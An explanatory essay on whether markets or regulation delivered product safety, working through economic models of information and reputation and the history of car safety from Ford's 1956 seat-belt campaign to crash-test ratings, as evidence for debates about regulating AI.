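# When markets delivered safety and when regulation was needed: the record of six industries and what it implies for AI

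## The question and how to read the historical evidence

Companies generally make their products safer because customers, investors and insurers reward them for it, or because the law requires it. Economists have argued for decades about how much each contributed to safety in cars, aviation, medicines, cigarettes, nuclear power and banking. The argument now extends to artificial intelligence because some of the people who build AI systems, or sell the chips for them, expect market rewards to be enough to make AI safe.

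The argument for relying on markets is roughly that customers abandon an AI system that harms them, so a developer seeking profit will make its systems safe, as makers of cars and aircraft supposedly did. Mark Zuckerberg, who heads Meta, argued in September 2026 that market forces and competition would push companies to make their models safe without an industry-wide slowdown (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*). The same week, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, told a San Francisco conference, "We don't need new regulations" (Stanciuc, 2026, *"We don't need any new laws," Jensen Huang tells Dreamforce*). According to the fuller account in UDN's *AI發展太快？*, a Taiwanese news report, Huang added that the market mechanisms already exist and that a company without confidence in a product's safety should not release it.

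Much of the historical argument comes from Yann LeCun, for years Meta's chief AI scientist. He told the BBC, as TechSpot reported, that asking how to make human-level AI safe is like asking someone in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe, before anyone had invented one. In an older passage on Muehlhauser's website, he likened a dangerous AI to a car with no seat belts, no brakes and a 1,000-horsepower engine that nobody can turn off, and said it would take a long run of stupid engineering mistakes to build such a thing. A reader's comment under *Transcript and brief response to Twitter conversation* quotes him second-hand as saying that, at worst, engineers will find no way to make these systems safe "and we won't deploy them".

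The underlying logic is Adam Smith's argument that the baker bakes good bread because it pays. The essay *Adam Smith meets AI doomers* sets out this logic and its best-known limit, which is that profit conflicts with the public good when the harm falls on people outside the transaction. Some people in the industry are more pessimistic, and told Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, that the race between labs, companies and countries may be impossible to reconcile with safety. The historical half of the optimists' claim, that customers made cars and aircraft safe, can be checked whatever one thinks of AI.

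### Market-driven and regulation-driven safety

Market-driven safety is safety that sellers provide because buyers, investors or insurers reward it, without a legal requirement. For example, an airline might replace a worn part early because a crash would drive away passengers. Regulation-driven safety is safety that sellers provide because a public rule, inspection or approval requires it. In the United States, a federal law from the 1990s requires airbags in every new car, which adds several hundred dollars to the price, according to Platypus Economics' *How Much Would You Pay to Prevent the AI Apocalypse?*

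The word "because" makes both definitions hard to apply. Some buyers would have paid for an airbag without a law, so the law changed nothing for them. Others would have kept the several hundred dollars. You can't tell which kind of buyer will purchase a car by looking at it in the showroom.

Liability law, insurance and published ratings lie between markets and regulation. Under liability law, a court can make a company pay for harm caused by its product. The court is a public body, but no official tells the company what to build, so the company weighs the price of a safer design against the damages it expects to pay. *A Well Traveled Path Forward for AI Products*, a newsletter essay, describes how this changes a carmaker's conduct before any case reaches court, because testing and prompt repairs become business decisions once a known defect could lead to costly claims. The essay would apply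 the same questions to AI developers, asking whether the company could have foreseen the harm, whether a reasonable design, warning or safeguard would have reduced the risk, and whether the failure contributed to the injury.

People who support liability for AI companies can still disagree about regulation. Marcus (2026), in *Liability, regulation, and AI's new false dichotomy*, complains that parts of the "technolibertarian right" call for liability and then use it as an argument against regulation. Marcus, a longstanding critic of the AI industry, wants liability too, but thinks it pointless without rules suited to AI. He seems at least partly right about the older industries, where courts deciding whether a manufacturer was careless often start from the public standard it was supposed to meet.

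Insurance also combines market and regulation. Insurers charge riskier customers more, as a market would lead them to, but many customers buy the policy only because the law requires it. Crash-test ratings are another mixed case. They are published scores of how well a car model protects its occupants in a standard test crash. A government agency may pay for the test, but the manufacturer can keep selling a badly rated car, and is punished only if buyers choose other cars. If cars improve after such a program begins, there is a case for crediting either the buyers or the agency. Classifying ratings as purely market or purely regulation would decide the question in advance, so it is better to record separately what the state did and how buyers responded.

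### The counterfactual problem

Aircraft, the optimists' favorite example, were subject to market pressure and regulation at the same time. LeCun himself seems to grant this. Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI*, a report of a conference session, describes him comparing the risk from future AI with that of airplanes and crediting both careful engineering and regulation. How much did each contribute to aircraft safety?

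Judging the effect of a rule or of market pressure requires a counterfactual, meaning what would have happened to accidents or deaths without it, which nobody ever observes. An invented example shows the difficulty. Suppose a product kills 100 people in year 1, then 90, 81, 73, 66 and 59 in the next five years, while the number of users stays the same. A safety law takes effect at the start of year 4.

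A supporter of the law compares average deaths in the three years before it (about 90) with the average in the three years after it (66) and reports a 27% fall. An opponent replies that the law did nothing, because deaths fell by a tenth a year both before and after it. The supporter assumes that without the law, deaths in years 4 to 6 would have stayed at about 90 a year, while the opponent assumes they would have kept falling at the same rate. We can't tell from the six numbers alone who is right.

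| Deaths (invented) | Year 4 | Year 5 | Year 6 | Effect of the law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed, with the law | 73 | 66 | 59 | |
| Without it, if the old trend had continued | 73 | 66 | 59 | none |
| Without it, if makers had run out of cheap improvements | 79 | 78 | 77 | 36 lives saved |
| Without it, if the law blocked a better design | 70 | 60 | 50 | 18 lives lost |

All three stories are believable. Early safety gains often come from fixing the obvious faults, and progress can stall when only expensive fixes remain. A law that prescribes a particular device can also keep a better one off the market.

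The years before the law are just as hard to interpret. Anyone who credits the market with falling deaths before regulation has to show that buyers caused the fall. No rule was in force during the drop from 100 to 81, but makers who saw a law coming may have redesigned early, in which case the law caused part of the drop. Hospitals may also have got better at saving the injured, or users may have become more experienced, in which case neither the market nor the law deserves the credit.

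### What can separate the two

The easiest method is a trend test. The researcher fits a curve to the years before the law, extends it, and checks whether later deaths fall below it. In the invented series, the result depends on the choice of curve. A constant percentage decline extends to 73, 66 and 59, which matches the series exactly, so the law appears to have had no effect. A straight line through the first three years extends to about 71, 62 and 52, so the law appears to have increased deaths. Real series are longer than three years, but sometimes only slightly. Trend tests also work best when a law takes full effect at once. A rule for new cars takes effect gradually as old cars wear out, so the test can miss a real effect that is spread over fifteen years.

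Researchers can instead compare countries or firms. If deaths fall by 20 in a country with a safety law and by 12 in a similar country without one, they attribute the difference of 8 to the law, since influences common to both countries, such as better medicine, cancel out. But countries tend to adopt safety laws after a terrible year, and a more ordinary year usually follows whatever the legislature does, so the comparison tends to overstate the law's effect. It understates the effect when a carmaker redesigns a model for the strict country and also sells it in the lax one, as may happen, because deaths then fall in both. Comparisons between firms are also skewed, because the companies that adopt a standard early were probably already more careful than the others.

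In a natural experiment, an arbitrary feature of law or administration determines who is subject to a rule. A regulation might cover firms with 50 or more employees, or apply on only one side of a state border. Firms just either side of the line should be otherwise similar, so a difference in their accident rates is evidence of the rule's effect. Good cases are rare, and the researcher has to argue that the firms really are similar. Firms that know about a 50-employee threshold may also stop hiring at 49. Even a clean result describes firms near the line and may not apply to very large ones.

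Random inspections remove most of these doubts, because a lottery decides which firms the inspectors visit. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 randomly inspected workplaces in California with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen. The Department of Labor's review of the study, which has the same title, describes the method as a comparison of changes over time in the two groups. Levine (2012) told a committee of the US House of Representatives that the inspected firms had 9% fewer injuries and 26% lower workers' compensation costs, with no discernible harm to their sales, credit ratings, employment or survival.

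The same three researchers later studied a much larger federal lottery and found a smaller effect. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) program targeted workplaces with injury rates two to four times the national average, and the sample covered 13,251 of them between 2001 and 2010. *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, a summary from Arnold Ventures, the foundation that supported the work, reports that selected workplaces had 3% fewer injuries serious enough to keep someone off work, over the year of inspection and the three years after it. Inspectors visited only about 80% of the selected workplaces, and the estimated reduction at those was 4%, or 0.8 injuries avoided per inspection. If that estimate is right, the agency spent about $4,250 per serious injury avoided, at roughly $3,400 an inspection.

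The difference between the groups may be due to chance. If inspections had no effect, a difference at least this large would still occur about 7 times in 100, and researchers conventionally require fewer than 5. Arnold Ventures rates the finding "highly suggestive" rather than strong evidence. However, inspectors visited 24% of the unselected workplaces within the following three years, which would tend to shrink the measured difference.

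The more serious limitation, for anyone interested in markets, would remain even with a perfect lottery. Every workplace in the draw was subject to the same safety law and could expect an inspection some day, so the experiment measures the effect of one more inspection within a regulated system. It doesn't show how dangerous the same factories would be without the law. The method also requires injuries to be common enough to compare, and the federal figures imply about 20 serious injuries per inspected workplace over four years. Nobody could run the same experiment on the regulation of nuclear reactors, because meltdowns are too rare. The AI harms that most worry people are rarer still, and Grey and Segerie (2025) point out in *The AI Risk Spectrum* that for the worst of them, learning from failure is impossible by definition.

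### Why these six industries

People on every side of the AI debate cite cars and aircraft. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, spoke on the same stage as Huang and also used cars, but to argue nearly the opposite. According to UDN, he said that when a rival has a safety failure, a responsible carmaker first examines its own record, then calls on the industry to set common standards, and eventually seeks international rules. Hanania (2026), in *What if We're Already "Solving" Alignment?*, complains that testing AI models with their safeguards off is like crash-testing cars without seatbelts or airbags and then concluding that cars are inherently unsafe. He also notes that cars, airplanes and railroads killed people as soon as they came into use, and takes this as a sign that the risks of a new technology usually become apparent quickly.

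The other four industries test the claim where it seems weaker. Cigarettes kill decades after purchase, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that risks become apparent quickly. Patients can seldom judge a medicine even after taking it. A reactor accident harms people who never chose to buy from the reactor's owner, and a bank failure can spread to banks that were themselves prudent. These industries were also chosen because they can be measured, since public agencies have long counted their deaths, crashes or failures and the main rules have dates.

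Still, choosing well-known cases can bias the sample in two opposite directions. Cars and airliners are familiar partly because they became safe enough to keep. A list of everyday technologies leaves out hydrogen airships and asbestos insulation, which also had paying customers, and so makes the past look safer than it was. Legislators and historians pay attention to an industry after a disaster, but few people study products that sellers made safe without a disaster or a statute. A list of notorious cases therefore tends to understate what markets can do.

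It is hard to say which bias is larger. All six industries now operate under substantial public rules, so none shows how a mature and dangerous industry behaves without them. The evidence on markets has to come from the decades before the main rules, from gaps in the rules, and from sellers who provide more safety than the law requires.

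## When markets supply safety on their own: the economic conditions

The claim that customers make products safe has a precise version in economics, and under the right assumptions it is correct. Suppose a company spends x dollars per unit on safety. Each unit has a chance p(x) of injuring its buyer, which falls as x rises, and an injury costs the buyer h dollars. A fully informed buyer adds the expected harm, p(x)h, to the price tag and buys from the company with the lowest total. To win her business, the company has to choose the x that minimizes

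x + p(x)h

The firm keeps spending on safety until the last dollar prevents one dollar of expected harm. This is also the social optimum, because it minimizes the combined cost of precautions and injuries. Polinsky and Shavell's *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* gives the example of a $25 chainsaw guard that cuts accident losses by $100. Buyers who understand this benefit will pay another $25 for the guard, so the manufacturer includes it.

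In this favorable case it doesn't matter whom the law holds responsible for injuries. Geistfeld (1997), in *Products Liability*, shows that a seller who has to compensate buyers adds p(x)h to its price and still wants to keep the total low. Daughety and Reinganum (2010), in *Economic Analysis of Products Liability*, add that because lawsuits cost money, society does better with no liability at all if buyers can observe the seller's precautions and know as much about the risk as the seller does.

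A monopolist has much the same incentive. Informed buyers will pay a dollar more for a product that spares them a dollar of expected harm, so the monopolist earns more by charging a high price for a safe product than by skimping on safety. Hua and Spier (2019) describe an exception in *Product Safety, Contracts, and Liability*: a firm with market power designs its product for the customer who is only just willing to buy, and that customer may care less about safety than most.

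A guard for a hypothetical table saw costs $30 and spares a weekend hobbyist $10 of expected injury and a professional $90. With equal numbers of each, the guard is worth $50 to the average buyer. But if the firm charges everyone the same price and wants to keep the hobbyists, it can raise that price by only $10, so it leaves the guard off. The firm doesn't want to promise compensation to injured customers either, because the professionals, who would pay the most for a saw, would also collect most of the compensation.

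### Buyers who notice or bear only part of the harm

Real buyers see risks imperfectly, and other people often share the harm. Let k be the fraction of the risk that buyers perceive and s the share of the harm that falls on them. The seller then minimizes

x + k·s·p(x)h

because buyers reward it only for reductions in harm that they notice and would have suffered themselves.

Suppose an injury costs $100,000 and the chance that a unit causes one is p(x) = 0.1/(10 + x), where x is the number of dollars spent on safety per unit. With no safety spending, 1 unit in 100 injures someone. The first $10 halves that chance, and the next $20 halves it again.

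| k·s | Safety spending per unit | Injuries per 1,000 units | Expected harm per unit | Spending plus harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $90 | 1 | $100 | $190 |
| 0.25 | $40 | 2 | $200 | $240 |
| 0.04 | $10 | 5 | $500 | $510 |
| 0.01 | $0 | 10 | $1,000 | $1,000 |

If buyers notice half the risk and bear half the harm, k·s is 0.25. The seller spends $50 less per unit on safety, and expected harm rises by $100. The exact figures depend on the invented curve. Some precautions, such as the chainsaw guard, are all-or-nothing. The guard is worth 100·k·s dollars to buyers, so if k·s falls below 0.25, they won't pay $25 for it and sellers stop offering it.

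The buyers' share s falls below 1 when a product injures bystanders, meaning people who neither bought nor sold it. Economists call this third-party harm, or an externality. Polinsky and Shavell's examples are fishermen after an oil spill and homeowners near an exploding chemical factory, who can't punish the company by taking their business elsewhere because they aren't its customers.

Insurance also lowers s, even for buyers who fully understand the risk. Geistfeld points out that health insurers don't ordinarily adjust premiums for the riskiness of the products their customers buy, so a fully insured buyer has no reason to pay for a safer one. In that extreme case, the seller's best choice is to spend nothing on safety. Policies rarely cover everything, so the actual effect is smaller.

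The perceived fraction k is harder to estimate, and it can exceed 1. Polinsky and Shavell cite surveys in which people judged deaths from home appliances accurately, underestimated those from X-rays and overestimated the danger of vaccines. Audi's US sales fell from 74,000 cars in 1985 to 22,943 in 1988 after reports that its cars accelerated by themselves. A US study then attributed the acceleration to the drivers. Shoppers pay over $400 for a year's supply of bottled water when the same amount from the tap costs 51 cents, partly because many believe bottled water is purer.

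Michael Spence showed in 1977, as Daughety and Reinganum summarize his finding, that a competitive market without liability provides the wrong amount of safety whether buyers overestimate or underestimate how safe the product is. Strict liability, under which the seller pays for harm even if it was not careless, restores the right amount. The seller then pays p(x)h itself, so buyers' beliefs no longer affect its choice of x.

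Underestimating risk is the more worrying error, since few people would want an agency to correct overestimation by making products less safe. Legal scholars disagree about which error is more common. In Geistfeld's account, both sides accept that people exaggerate dangers that have been pointed out to them. Howard Latin argues, persuasively in Geistfeld's view, that nobody points out most product risks. For example, someone who has used a ladder a hundred times without falling concludes that ladders are safe.

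### Lemons, experience goods and credence goods

Sellers often know which units of a product are dangerous, while buyers may know only how many are. This information gap can ruin a market even when nobody misjudges the average risk.

Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, worked this out for used cars. In his example, put into dollars, cars are worth anything from $0 to $2,000 to their owners, spread evenly, and buyers value each car at one and a half times what its owner does. Every car ought to be sold. At a price of $1,000, though, only the owners of cars worth less than $1,000 to them will sell. Those cars are worth an average of $500 to their owners and $750 to buyers, so buyers won't pay $1,000. If the price drops to $750, the owners of the better cars withdraw and the average falls again. At any price, the cars on offer are worth on average only three quarters of that price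 to buyers, so nobody trades.

The market collapses completely only with numbers like Akerlof's, and trade would survive if buyers valued cars at more than twice what the owners did. But the pressure against good quality is more general, because a seller who improves its own goods mainly raises the average by which buyers judge every seller's goods. Akerlof concluded that the cost of dishonesty includes both the money cheated customers lose and the loss of honest business that is driven out.

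The same logic applies to safety spending. If buyers can't tell a carefully made product from a careless one, a company that spends $90 a unit gets the same price as one that spends nothing. Even if buyers know the average risk perfectly, they attach no value to any one seller's precautions, so k is effectively zero for that seller.

Whether the information gap closes after purchase depends on the product. Buyers learn the quality of an experience good, such as a restaurant meal, by using it. The term comes from Phillip Nelson's 1970 work. In 1973, Michael Darby and Edi Karni added credence goods, whose quality buyers cannot judge reliably even after use. An example is a car repair that may never have been necessary.

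Safety is often closer than it looks to a credence good, meaning one whose quality buyers can't judge even after using it. Geistfeld imagines an unsafe product that doubles the risk of injury from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000. Almost everyone who buys either version will have no accident and learn almost nothing about its safety. Even 10,000 buyers who pooled their experience would struggle to tell which version they had. The safe version would cause one accident on average, and the dangerous version would cause one or none about 41% of the time. Among 100,000 buyers, the averages are 10 accidents and 20, and the dangerous version would cause 10 or fewer only about 1% of the time. Someone has to count accidents on that scale, whether a magazine, an insurer or a government agency.

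If enough buyers are well informed about safety, sellers may have to satisfy them, which benefits inattentive buyers too. Sellers could also volunteer the information. A company with a safer product should want to publish its accident record, and buyers should then suspect companies that don't, which should push the rest to publish. Geistfeld finds it puzzling that this doesn't happen. One explanation is that buyers overreact to any mention of danger, so the first company to publish an honest injury rate would scare away customers.

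A warranty that covers injuries could serve the same purpose without any statistics. The maker of an unsafe product would have to charge more to cover its claims, so buyers could look for the cheapest product with a full warranty. This works less well if the manufacturer's own insurance premium doesn't depend on how dangerous its products are. According to Geistfeld, a US government study found that such premiums were usual in the 1970s, though insurers have since largely fixed the problem.

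### What a reputation has to be worth

Cheating may be profitable for a seller even if buyers are certain to discover it. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, assume that no court enforces quality, that managers place no value on honesty for its own sake, and that if a company sells one bad unit, every buyer knows by the next period and never buys from it again.

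Klein and Leffler show that even this threat fails at the ordinary competitive price. A seller whose price only just covers the cost of a safe product earns nothing extra by staying honest, so it has nothing to lose. The threat works only if a trusted seller earns a reputation premium, an extra profit on each sale that it would lose if caught selling an unsafe product.

To find how large the premium must be, let a safe unit cost c_H and an unsafe one c_L, let r be the interest rate, and let p now stand for the price. The seller sells one unit per period. Klein and Leffler have buyers find out after one period, but the calculation extends easily to T periods. An honest seller earns p − c_H in every period, forever, which is worth (p − c_H)/r today. A cheat earns the larger margin p − c_L, but only for the first T periods. Honesty pays if

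(p − c_H)/r ≥ ((p − c_L)/r)·(1 − (1+r)^−T)

Writing p − c_L as (p − c_H) + (c_H − c_L) and rearranging gives

p − c_H ≥ (c_H − c_L)·((1+r)^T − 1)

The left side is the premium, and the right side is the saving from cheating multiplied by a factor that grows quickly with the time buyers take to find out. Suppose the unsafe version saves $10 a unit and the interest rate is 10% a year. The premium has to be $1 if buyers find out after one year, about $6 after five years, $16 after ten and $57 after twenty. If the safe product costs $100 to make and buyers take twenty years to find out, reputation can keep the seller honest only at a price of about $157. The delay is even longer for cigarettes, so the premium would have to be higher still.

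A company that is short of cash, or whose managers expect to leave soon, behaves as if r were higher. If r is 30%, the premium needed for a five-year delay rises from $6 to $27. The formula also assumes that buyers who leave never come back. Tylenol's market share fell from 35% to 5% in 1982 after seven people died from contaminated capsules. The manufacturer introduced tamper-resistant packaging and handed out coupons, and the share was back to 24% by the end of the year. If a company that cheats loses only half its future premium, the premium has to be twice as large.

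Competition can undermine reputation in this model, though optimists tend to treat the two as allies. If rivals undercut one another until price equals cost, they eliminate the premium that made honesty worthwhile. Klein and Leffler answer that newcomers attracted by the premium may spend it on advertising and other investments that are worthless outside the brand. This spending uses up the extra profit, but a firm that cheated would still lose its investment. Klein and Leffler find an early form of the idea in Adam Smith, who observed that goldsmiths earn more than equally skilled workmen because customers trust them with precious metals.

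### Courts, regulators and the Polinsky–Shavell argument

If buyers can't enforce safety, courts or regulators may have to. Steven Shavell proposed four criteria in 1984 for choosing between liability and regulation:

- Who knows more about the risk and the cost of reducing it? If it is the company, liability leaves the choice of precautions to the better-informed party. A regulator may know more if the danger takes expensive research to understand.
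- Can the company pay for the harm it might cause? A company with $50 million in assets loses at most $50 million, even if it does $1 billion of damage.
- Would the victims sue? They may not if each has lost little, or if nobody can prove which company was responsible.
- What does the system cost to run? Courts have work to do only after someone is hurt, while inspectors have to visit safe companies as well.

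The first and last criteria usually favor liability, and the second and third favor regulation. These two also fit the earlier formula. If victims sue successfully with probability q, and the company can pay only a fraction a of the damages, then under liability alone it minimizes x + q·a·p(x)h. If q and a are both one half, the company in the worked example spends $40 instead of $90, as it did when buyers noticed half the risk and bore half the harm.

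Shavell was writing about accidents between strangers. Customers can also decide whether to buy, which changes the comparison between liability and regulation, as Miceli, Rabon and Segerson (2012) show in *Liability versus Regulation for Controlling Product-Related Risks*. Some people are much more vulnerable to a product than others, for instance because they have a food allergy or are prone to a drug's side effects. If the law compensates them fully for injuries, they have no reason to avoid the product. A safety standard leaves the loss with them, so the most vulnerable stay away if they understand the danger. Miceli and colleagues therefore prefer regulation when buyers judge risks fairly accurately, and liability when buyers badly underestimate the risks.

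In 2010 Shavell and Mitchell Polinsky argued that for many widely sold products, liability to customers isn't worth its cost. Market forces and regulation already push companies toward safety, so liability adds little, yet victims and companies together spend more than a dollar on legal expenses for every dollar that victims receive. They accept a stronger case for liability to strangers, whom the market doesn't protect. It can be hard to separate customers from strangers, as John Goldberg and Benjamin Zipursky objected with the example of a smoker's family, who breathe the smoke but may not have bought the cigarettes.

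Polinsky and Shavell's evidence comes mostly from the 1970s and 1980s, when product lawsuits multiplied. Makers of small private aircraft spent $24 million on liability claims in 1976 and $210 million in 1986, yet the fatal accident rate fell more slowly than before. One later study found that liability had raised the accident rate, because it depressed sales of new aircraft and left people flying older, more dangerous ones. Lawsuits over the vaccine against diphtheria, whooping cough and tetanus rose from an average of 2 a year in 1978–1980 to 217 in 1985–1987, but the vaccine stayed essentially the same. John Graham found no measurable effect of liability on American road deaths between 1950 and 1988. He also examined five safety problems in vehicles and concluded that other pressures would eventually have produced every improvement without liability.

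These are trend comparisons, and their usual weakness is that other causes of accidents were changing too. Graham's "eventually" is also an important qualification, because he thought liability had sped up some of the improvements.

Another reply is that reputation and liability reinforce each other. Polinsky and Shavell acknowledge that a drug's side effects may reach the press only because patients sue. In the reputation formula, if a lawsuit exposes a danger after ten years instead of twenty, the necessary premium falls from $57 to $16. The company then improves its product because it fears losing customers, and a researcher who asks it why may credit the market with an effect that began in court. This is a good reason to doubt that liability adds nothing, though it doesn't show that lawsuits are a cheap way to publicize risks.

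### Six conditions for market-driven safety

The models and examples point to six conditions that make market-driven safety likely. Each is a matter of degree, and a product can meet only some of them.

1. Buyers can see the risk. This is more likely for popular products, because reporters take an interest in a defect that affects tens of thousands of people. Polinsky and Shavell doubt that a local manufacturer's faulty space heater would get more than a brief mention.

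2. Buyers bear the harm. Someone who buys a small plane to fly it will be on board if it fails, and has every reason to study its safety record first.

3. Harm comes soon, and people can trace it to the product. Odwalla's juice sales fell by 90% in 1996 after contaminated juice killed one person and made sixty others ill. A slow-acting carcinogen in the same bottles might have cost the company nothing for years.

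4. Failures are frequent and small enough to learn from. The regulars at a neighborhood restaurant soon hear about repeated food poisoning and can eat elsewhere. If a product fails once in a generation and kills thousands, its customers get no such practice.

5. The seller has future business and assets to lose. Large companies with many product lines and long horizons are usually protective of their names. A company on the edge of bankruptcy has little left for customers or courts to take.

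6. A safer alternative is on sale. Cirrus became the best-selling maker of four-seat, single-engine planes partly by fitting a parachute that can lower the whole aircraft to the ground. Until a manufacturer offered one, a pilot who wanted that protection could only buy a plane without it or stay on the ground.

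## Cars: did buyers pay for safety before and after crash-test ratings?

Cars meet most of the six conditions. Buyers ride in the product and bear much of the harm when it fails. Crashes are sudden and common, carmakers have plenty of future business to lose, and a safer model is often for sale. But for most of the twentieth century, buyers could hardly judge the risk because they had little information about which cars protected people in a crash. Ford tried to tell them through advertising in 1955. A government agency began publishing crash-test results in 1978, and insurers later did the same.

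### Ford's Lifeguard campaign

Ford sold its 1956 models with a set of safety features called Lifeguard Design. According to *Seat Belts* (Ronan, 1979), a history written for the US Department of Transportation, every car had reinforced door latches meant to stay shut in a crash, a steering wheel that would collapse slowly under the driver's weight, and a mirror with a plastic backing to hold broken glass. Ford charged $25 extra for seat belts plus padding on the dashboard and sun visors, or $16 for the padding alone. The belts therefore seem to have added $9, though Ronan elsewhere gives a price of about $30 for a front pair with installation.

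Ford considered it too risky to make seat belts standard. Five belts in each of 1.5 million cars, at about $5 a belt, would have cost about $37.5 million, and the company didn't know whether buyers wanted them.

Ford raised its advertising budget by 30%, to almost $22 million, and set aside a third of it for safety. On live television, a crane lifted a car by its seat belt. Chevrolet, which had restyled its cars that year, advertised that "the hot one's even hotter". Chevrolet's parent company, General Motors (GM), began to pull ahead of Ford in late December. In late January Ford's management told its publicists to play down safety, and by late summer the company's advertisements no longer mentioned it.

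The Henry Ford's museum page *1956 Ford Ad, "You'll Be Safer in a '56 Ford!"* records that many people in the industry concluded that "Safety doesn't sell". They could also point to Nash, a smaller carmaker that put seat belts in 40,000 cars in 1949 and found a year later that people had used only 1,000 of the belts.

The sales figures don't support so strong a conclusion. Sales fell across the industry in 1956, but Ford's share of new-car registrations rose from 27.6% in 1955 to 28.4%, while GM's stayed at 50.8%. *1956 Ford Lifeguard Design, Pioneer in Auto Safety*, an article on the car-enthusiast site Mac's Motor City Garage, also finds that Ford neither gained nor lost against Chevrolet, and adds that the Lifeguard features remained available at least through the 1959 model year. Some Ford officials believed that the campaign had sold about 200,000 more cars than expected in a year when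 Chevrolet had the newer styling. Nobody can check that claim, because nobody can know how many cars Ford would have sold without the campaign. A steady market share is consistent with a campaign that helped, hurt a little or made no difference.

Orders for the optional equipment are better evidence, because each buyer decided separately whether to pay for it. According to a Ford press release, one in seven buyers ordered belts, though Ronan also cites a lower figure of 11.2%. The padding went into 45% of cars. For comparison, 25% of Ford's customers had ordered automatic transmission in its first year, 6% tinted glass and 4% power steering. Ford boasted that no option in its history had caught on so fast, which was true of the padding but not of the belts.

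Still, the demand for belts surprised Ford. Robert McNamara, who ran the Ford division, told a congressional committee that buckle makers used to supplying 50 a month were getting orders for 1,000 a day. Dealers ran short, so the order figures may understate how many buyers wanted belts.

Roughly six buyers in seven still went without belts, and across the industry only 5% to 7% bought them. It seems that a substantial minority would pay for safety in 1956 and most buyers would not. Selling belts as an option suited that market and avoided the problem of the hypothetical table saw, whose maker left off a guard that half its customers would have bought.

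Ronan, citing the consumer advocate Ralph Nader and two doctoral dissertations, claims that Ford retreated because GM pressured it. In this account, a GM executive telephoned Ford's head of sales in December 1955 to complain, and others at GM worked through former colleagues who had moved to Ford. They argued that talk of collisions took the romance out of driving and would reduce sales for every carmaker. The account comes from GM's critics, and disappointing sales alone could explain Ford's decision. If the account is true, carmakers had a shared interest in keeping quiet about danger, and GM, the largest of them, acted on it.

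### What buyers could not know

Researchers at Cornell University reported in December 1954 that ejection more than doubled the risk of significant injury, but many motorists still believed they were better off being thrown clear of a crash. In the Cornell data, fire followed 0.2% of injury-producing accidents and 0.3% involved submersion, yet people also feared that a seat belt would trap them in a burning or sinking car.

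Even well-informed motorists couldn't tell a good seat belt from a bad one. The number of belt manufacturers rose from about 8 to 125 as carmakers began to offer belts. Early in 1956 Consumers Union, a nonprofit that tests products, bought 39 brands and tested them using methods devised at Cornell. Two-thirds failed, with broken buckles, torn stitching and anchors that gave way. The failures included belts that Chevrolet, Pontiac, Studebaker and Packard sold as options. Shoppers couldn't check in a store whether a belt would withstand 3,000 pounds of force, so a careful manufacturer had no easy way to prove that its belt was worth a higher price.

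A common standard would have helped. The American Standards Association met to discuss writing one, but the carmakers' trade association, which GM dominated, objected that the Society of Automotive Engineers was already working on the subject. The society published recommendations in November 1955, but the bad belts were still on sale the following spring.

Comparing whole cars was even harder. Ford had matched 81 crashed cars that had belts with 81 similar ones that didn't, and found about 60% fewer injuries with belts. This was useful evidence about belts, but it didn't help a buyer choose between a Ford and a Chevrolet. Ford's showroom brochures did show pictures of crashed Fords beside pictures of crashed Chevrolets, but buyers had reason to doubt that Ford had chosen the pictures fairly.

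### How crash-test ratings began

The first federal safety standards for cars took effect in 1968. They set a minimum, so they didn't tell buyers which cars exceeded it. In 1978 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal agency for road safety, started the New Car Assessment Program to provide that information. *Lives saved through the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's crashworthiness ratings program* (Schumacher, Teoh and Nolan, 2026) describes the program's first test as equivalent to a full head-on collision with an identical car.

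The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a nonprofit funded by insurers, published its first crash-test ratings in 1995. In that test, 40% of the car's front hits a barrier at 40 miles per hour, as in a slightly off-center collision with another car. IIHS then rates the car good, acceptable, marginal or poor. It added a side test in 2003, a roof test in 2009 and a harsher frontal test in 2012, in which only a quarter of the front hits the barrier.

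Insurers had a reason to publish what carmakers kept to themselves. They pay for injuries and repairs whoever built the car, so safer designs save them money, at least until competition forces them to pass the savings on in lower premiums. A poor rating doesn't hurt an insurer, but a carmaker that published the same test would draw attention to its rivals' better models or its own worse ones. Insurance can weaken a driver's own interest in buying a safe car, as in the previous section's models, but it also gives insurers a large financial interest in car safety.

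One insurer acting alone would have had less reason to pay for crash tests, since its competitors could read the results for free, but joint funding solved this problem. According to IIHS's *Who we are*, the three associations that founded the institute in 1959 represented 80% of the American car insurance market. An affiliate set up in 1972 pools insurers' claims data and publishes the losses for each make and model. Schumacher and colleagues put the members' contributions over the years at $600 million. They estimate that the tests saved about 48,000 lives, assuming the share of good cars would otherwise never have risen.

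As well as relying on buyers, the insurers campaigned for a rule requiring airbags and won a Supreme Court case about it.

### Did sales follow the ratings?

McCarthy (1990), in *Consumer demand for vehicle safety*, combined a national survey of households that had bought new cars with data on the cars. People were more likely to choose a model with better crash protection when other features were held equal, and McCarthy concluded that publishing test results was good policy. But safe cars may also be well made in ways that the data don't record, so buyers who seem to be paying for safety may be paying for general quality.

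IIHS asked dealers about sales just before and just after it announced crash-test results, to see whether buyers responded. It surveyed 206 Volvo dealers in 2012. Cicchino then interviewed managers at 275 Subaru and 275 Jeep dealerships in the summer of 2013 (*Effects of small overlap frontal crash test results on vehicle sales*, 2013). The changes below compare the week after each announcement with the week before. The Volvo figures come from IIHS's *Subaru, Volvo dealers report sales boost from good crash test ratings* (2013).

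| Model | Result in the new frontal test | Change in the model's sales | Change in the whole brand's sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo S60 | good | +41% | +18% |
| Subaru Forester | good | +14% | +11% |
| Jeep Patriot | poor | −2% | +1% |

The president of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) said of the results, "Safety sells." But IIHS was measuring the influence of its own ratings and relied on figures from dealers. Two weeks of sales also can't show whether the extra customers were new or had just bought a month earlier than planned.

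At least in the first week, sales of the safe cars rose, but sales of the Patriot barely changed even though it had earned the lowest possible rating. This weakens the optimists' argument, which depends on customers avoiding unsafe products.

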